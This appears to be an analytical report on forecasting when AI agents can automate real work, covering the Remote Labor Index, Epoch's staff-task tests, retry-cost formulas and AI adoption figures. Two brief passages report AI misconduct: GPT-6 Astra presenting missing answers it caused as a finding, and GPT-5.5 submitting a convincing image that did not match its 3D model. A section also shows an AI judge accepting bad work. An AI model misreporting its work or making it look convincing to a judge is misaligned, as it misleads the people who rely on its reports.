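METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

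If success on office tasks also began to improve twice as fast in late 2025, agents would reach 90 percent in 2027 instead of 2029, and 99 percent in about 2031 instead of 2036. But METR's estimate comes from a general index of AI ability, and workers' ratings may not rise in step with it.

The survey's self-contained tasks bias the forecast in the opposite direction, because real work seldom comes with all the necessary information in one paragraph. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* compares two tests of professional work. In OpenAI's test, which gave detailed instructions for self-contained tasks, raters preferred the best model's work to a professional's in 47 percent of cases. In the other, which used real clients' briefs to freelancers, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The two tests also covered different kinds of work,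 so the gap isn't entirely due to the briefs.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its employees' tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output, so this figure doesn't mean the same thing as the survey's 70 percent.

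In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a low text limit that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A manager who read only the report might well have rated it usable without edits.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's index of AI ability, met Epoch's standard for employees. The test is biased against models because Epoch drops tasks once models can do them. It had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right in one try and that Epoch now partly automates.

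The other weakness is that the shape of the curve near 100 percent is uncertain. The survey's data lie mostly between 44 and 67 percent success, so forecasting a date for 99 percent requires extending the curve far beyond them. Mertens and colleagues found that the logistic and complementary log-log curves give similar success rates for 2030. But the curves' dates for reaching 99 percent are two years apart, and their dates for reaching the payment's threshold are four years apart. Both curves also assume that success can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent, which it can't if some requests are too ambiguous for any answer to satisfy the manager.

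The survey also can't identify tasks that are ready now, because it collected at most two examples of each. If models always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks, employers could already automate the ones where models always succeed.

### Faster progress on freelance projects

Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, the test with real clients' briefs, have risen much faster than the survey's trend. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent got the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if its work satisfied the brief at least as well as the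 professional's and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is an increase of 3.3 in log-odds in a little over a year, about nine times the survey's pace. If log-odds kept rising at that rate, the figure would pass 90 percent in late summer 2027 and 99 percent before the middle of 2028. This pace depends heavily on one model. In the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra reaches only about 21 percent, though even that would imply more than six times the survey's pace.

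Part of the increase came from better harnesses. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a separate critic agent that sent work back for revision. Employers can use the same methods, so this progress is real, but the gain from adding a desktop can't be repeated. The projects agents completed first may also have been easier than those that remain. A one-year trend is therefore a poor basis for predicting when agents will get from 41 to 99 percent.

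Still, progress on freelance projects would have to slow a great deal to match the survey's pace. The late dates in the earlier table should therefore be treated as one end of a wide range, even though Mertens and colleagues call their forecast aggressive.

The two sources agree about task length. Agents' success on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. These were complete projects with real files, so the survey's short prompts and word limit can't fully explain why it found a similar pattern. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

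### The cost of failed attempts

A common argument against automating long tasks is that failed attempts become too expensive. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, an agent that keeps trying will need 1/p attempts on average. It is cheaper than a person who charges h when

a/p < h

Under Ord's constant hazard, success halves with every additional half-life, T₅₀, so a task of length t takes 2^(t/T₅₀) attempts on average. If the costs of both the agent and the person grow in proportion to t, the agent is cheaper only when

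t < T₅₀ × log₂(h/a)

An agent that costs a tenth as much as a person per attempt can therefore take on tasks up to 3.3 half-lives long, or about 133 hours if its half-life is 40 hours. Cutting its price by another 90 percent would only double that limit. The claim that cheaper AI can't overcome the cost of retries on long tasks is based on this calculation.

The reasoning is correct, but the conclusion assumes a fixed half-life and a constant hazard, and both assumptions may be wrong. The limit doubles when the half-life doubles, and METR's latest doubling time is under four months. A constant hazard also makes the number of attempts grow exponentially with task length, so a task ten times as long as the half-life would take 1,024 attempts. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which fits METR's data better, implies about 16. In the worker survey, a tenfold increase in task length raises the average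 number of attempts only from 1.7 to 1.9.

Someone has to check whether each attempt succeeded, and the cost of checking doesn't fall when AI gets cheaper. If each check costs 15 percent of what a person would charge for the job, and each attempt by the agent costs 10 percent, the agent is worth retrying on tasks of up to two half-lives. Cutting the agent's price by 90 percent raises that limit only to 2.6 half-lives.

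The agent's own costs aren't always small, either. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 spent the full amount each time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 from a professional. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would mean about $360 per acceptable project, which is below the average professional price but above the typical one of $200.

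Retries help only if the employer can tell which attempt succeeded before anything takes effect. With a perfect check and independent attempts, an agent with 70 percent success would complete 97.3 percent of tasks within three tries. That is enough for the support reply and would save more than seven years of waiting at the survey's pace. A good set of tests can come close to such a check for software, but an agent can't retry a payment that has already gone out.

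A poor check can make retries harmful. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall results for older models matched people's. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. Even if it accepted every good project, about two-thirds of the work it accepted was bad. An employer who let GPT-5.5 retry until this judge accepted the work would mostly get bad work that looked convincing.

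In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it to notice the mismatch. Agents are bad at using software that way, so AI judges are weakest on much of the work where agents most need checking.

### How companies use AI now

Software companies use AI more heavily than almost anyone, yet people still supervise most of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged that Claude took the lead in about a quarter of its research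 and development work and did none of it entirely alone.

The break-even formula predicts something like this. An experienced programmer can often review a change much faster than write it, so the review threshold is low. Because a serious bug can cost a great deal, an agent can do most of the typing long before it is worth letting it work unsupervised. The 88 percent doesn't show how much each person contributed, though. Some may have rewritten half the code and others typed one sentence of instructions.

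The payments company Klarna moved faster in customer service. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the assistant's first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time staff. By May 2025, Klarna was recruiting people again, and its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. In the formula's terms, Klarna seems to have underestimated the loss per error. It kept the assistant for routine questions but changed which cases went to human staff.

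Adoption across the whole economy is much lower. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a Gallup survey published in November, 53 percent of American employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

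None of these figures measures unsupervised deployment. An accountant who asks a chatbot to reword an email counts as a user, and so does a company whose agents issue thousands of refunds a day. So the surveys show where AI has spread, but not whether the dates in the earlier table are right.

### Whether tolerant tasks came first

Which jobs are automated first depends on whether a machine can do the work and costs less than a person, as well as on how much error the work tolerates. Workers rate a housekeeper's mistakes as among the least serious of any occupation, yet cleaners have not been among the first to be replaced. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the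 past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

Success rates don't explain the order either. In the worker survey, models did worse on computing tasks than on office administration or the written parts of repair work, yet computing firms are among the heaviest users of AI. The computing tasks were longer, but in this survey length accounts for only a few percentage points of difference in success rate.

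Easy checking fits the pattern better. Tests catch many programming errors before they do damage, and programmers can undo most of the others, so the average loss per error is low even though software can fail disastrously. Publishing firms also use AI heavily, and an editor can check a draft by reading it. Among the tasks AI could already do, people do seem to have adopted it early for those that tolerate errors, but that tolerance came as much from checks and easy repairs as from low stakes.

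Software had other advantages that make this hard to prove. Programs and their documentation were already in a form that models could read, AI developers trained models heavily on code, and software companies employ people who know how to set up agents. A hospital or a law firm may have tasks that tolerate just as much error but keep the necessary records in several systems that don't connect.

The cost of making those connections can delay adoption for years after an agent is accurate enough. Mertens and colleagues gave each model the information it needed, but they point out that collecting it in a real company can be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. Much of that cost is fixed, so small firms will often wait for a supplier to sell a finished product. Some tasks, such as prescribing, will also need a change in the law.

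Automating a task doesn't necessarily reduce demand for people to do the work around it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work conducted with the hiring platform Upwork, found that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. The budgets and hours may be larger because clients who choose such projects had more ambitious plans to begin with. But if cheap first drafts lead clients to order more work, freelancers could be busy checking and combining what agents produce for some time after the agents meet the threshold for individual tasks.
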